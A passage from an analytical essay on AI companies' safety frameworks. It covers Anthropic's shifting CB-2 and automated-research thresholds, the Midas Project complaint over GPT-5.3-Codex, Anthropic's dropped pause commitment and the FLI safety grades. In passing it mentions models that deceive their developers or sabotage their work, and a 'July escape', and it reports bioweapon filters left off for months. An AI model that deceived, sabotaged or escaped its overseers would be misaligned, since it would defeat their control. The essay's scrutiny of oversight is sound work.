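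Anthropic gave more weight to the second group of results, which fits the definition of CB-2. A model that works fast but has bad judgement can save a team three weeks without replacing the expert who knows which idea will work. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but asks what higher score would have changed it. It is unclear from the definition of CB-2 whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough or the model would have needed an 8. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

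Anthropic could have chosen a score before running the exercise. It gave up fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or trigger an alarm too early. That is a good reason not to let one score decide everything, but a company could still say in advance which results would count as alarming and explain afterwards if it departed from that standard.

The experts' role is another weakness. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published on LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't reached CB-2, but finds that the decision relied on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also says that one automated test may have understated the model's ability. The model's budget for designing RNA sequences was a million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), worth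 about $50, while people had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the salaries the review quotes.

The review mainly criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of its judgement on these weapons. Outside groups did test other abilities. METR (2026) examined how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. But METR's work doesn't rule on Anthropic's thresholds either, and METR noted when it tested Opus 5.5 that it was not trying to verify compliance with any of them.

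Anthropic wouldn't have had to withhold Mythos 5.2 even if the model had been judged to have reached CB-2. For CB-2, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards. Whether a model is judged to have reached CB-2 therefore makes less practical difference than the added danger would suggest.

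A company can also fail to keep its safeguards switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from those chats over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report in August, as its policy requires, but someone reading the policy could not have known about the gap while it lasted.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

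In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. In a complaint about the release that month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cyber ability. These safeguards protect against harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and are separate from measures that stop criminals from misusing it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53.

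OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. The company interpreted it as requiring these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts had confirmed this. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

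The reading has some basis, because a model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to do great damage on its own initiative than one that can keep working for a week. But OpenAI could have added the condition to its framework before the release, when nobody would have suspected it of choosing an interpretation to suit the model. Explaining the condition in the release documents instead made the company look as if it had done that.

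Outsiders can read the framework and argue about whether it required autonomy as well as cyber ability, but it is much harder for them to check whether the model lacked autonomy, because the answer depends on OpenAI's choice of indirect tests and its staff's opinion. If the Midas Project had lost the argument about wording, it would have had little chance of winning the one about the facts.

Only California's attorney general could have sought penalties, and the complaint doesn't seem to have led to a public ruling on what the clause meant. His November lawsuit against OpenAI was about the July escape.

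An outsider could therefore embarrass OpenAI but couldn't hold it to the stricter reading. One remedy would be for a regulator to read companies' frameworks as courts often read contracts, interpreting an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Companies would then have a strong reason to remove ambiguities before releasing a model, though they might also promise less.

Anthropic puts its voluntary promises and its legal duties in separate documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains the voluntary promises and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53. The attorney general would probably judge compliance by the framework, so Anthropic might break a promise in the policy without facing a penalty, though the law's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

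### Thresholds that moved

Companies have often rewritten their frameworks, sometimes shortly before releasing a model that the old wording might have affected. The changes and reasons below come from Anthropic's current policy, mostly its changelog, with the reason for the February 2026 change taken from its introduction.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently became a prompt for more tests, and no longer triggered stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability didn't justify those safeguards |
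| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders | The main danger came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees who might steal a model |
| February 2026 | Industry-wide recommendations replaced much of what the company had promised to do alone | A careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful in charge |
| May 2026 | A new definition of CB-2 | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
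| July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated AI research | The threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that security standard to. The new definition of CB-2 took effect on 26 May 2026, two days before the release of Claude Opus 4.8 and shortly before the release of Mythos 5.

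*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database tracking companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's earlier definition of the CB-2 threshold was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new definition, a model has to replace a world-leading specialist. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

It looks like more than that, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new CB-2, but also that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Someone applying the earlier wording could reasonably have concluded that Mythos 5 had met the threshold. Anthropic may still be right that the new definition describes the danger better, since a shortage of expertise could well be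 what prevents most groups from inventing a weapon.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research for a different reason. In February 2026 the company admitted that ruling out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force was increasingly hard and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

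Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools made up the whole loss. Research would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic says this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. That position is coherent, but the company would depend heavily on AI tools whose contribution the threshold didn't measure. If the shortage ended, progress might double almost at once, leaving Anthropic little time to add the safeguards.

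Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. He objects strongly to Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold of 2. But the estimate and the threshold may measure different things, since Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

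OpenAI has made similar changes. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to its other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it disclosed the change publicly and met other conditions. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, the kind of risk OpenAI had removed from its list.

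### The promise to stop

The most important revision changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

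Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk and that its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither covers the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and one of them is reckless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

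As the UK government summarised it, the companies' Seoul commitment made no exception for cases where competitors are reckless. Anthropic could argue that it still decides which risks are intolerable, and that a risk rivals would impose anyway is tolerable. If that argument is allowed, the commitment rules out almost nothing during a race.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the change a breach of contract. It also means that the hard commitment was less firm than it sounded, and Karnofsky more or less concedes this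 when he says it was easy to get the wrong impression.

### When is a revision fair?

There is a strong case for letting companies change their safety rules. Nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would turn out to be dangerous, and some of the early rules were bad, so keeping them would not have made a company safer. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, but found that teams were rushing tests they could have improved. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late. It had also promised a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in computing power, but its testers had no reliable way to measure that margin.

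But a threshold is supposed to bind the company when it becomes inconvenient. If Anthropic can redefine CB-2 two days before a release, readers in 2025 could learn little from the old definition about what the company would do in 2026. Good reasons for the change don't fully solve this, because the people who judge them work for the company that benefits.

As a simple safeguard, Anthropic could assess its next model under both the old and the new wording and publish both results. If Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 under both definitions, the revision would not have affected the result, and critics could stop worrying about it. If the model crossed only the old threshold, Anthropic would have to defend the difference publicly. This would add little work, since the company already publishes a marked-up copy of each revision.

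Anthropic would still make the decision internally. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and make the final judgement, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report also leaves out information needed to assess the risk. A disputed judgement about biological weapons doesn't require an outside review, although the trust can ask for one.

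Employees may be the most effective check. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and they can report violations anonymously. A third party also reviews Anthropic about once a year, but only for compliance with its procedures. The reviewer could find that Anthropic had failed to send a report to its board, but couldn't overrule the company's view of Mythos 5.2.

### Grading existential safety

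The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades AI companies in several areas, including "existential safety". In the July and December 2025 editions, no company scored above a D in that area. Anthropic had the best overall grade in July, a C+.

For existential safety, the panel considers whether a company has published a credible strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and what research the company does on the problem. The panel works from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so it can judge how well a company has explained its plans and compare that explanation with what other companies have published.

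A grade of D doesn't measure the chance of extinction. A company could fail for lack of a plan yet pose almost no danger because it has no advanced models, and even an excellent plan wouldn't guarantee that a company kept control of its systems. The grades can't show whether the panel was worried about extinction or permanent disempowerment, since a weak plan for controlling superintelligence would be a reason to worry about either. Companies can also improve their grades by publishing more, which helps outsiders but doesn't by itself make a model safer.

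Even so, the index has one advantage over the frameworks, because the companies don't grade themselves. Their low grades also fit Hubinger's statement in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The panel could test the frameworks more directly by asking each company, before its next model is finished, to name a result that would stop the release. It could then give a low grade to any company that refused or that changed its answer after seeing the results.
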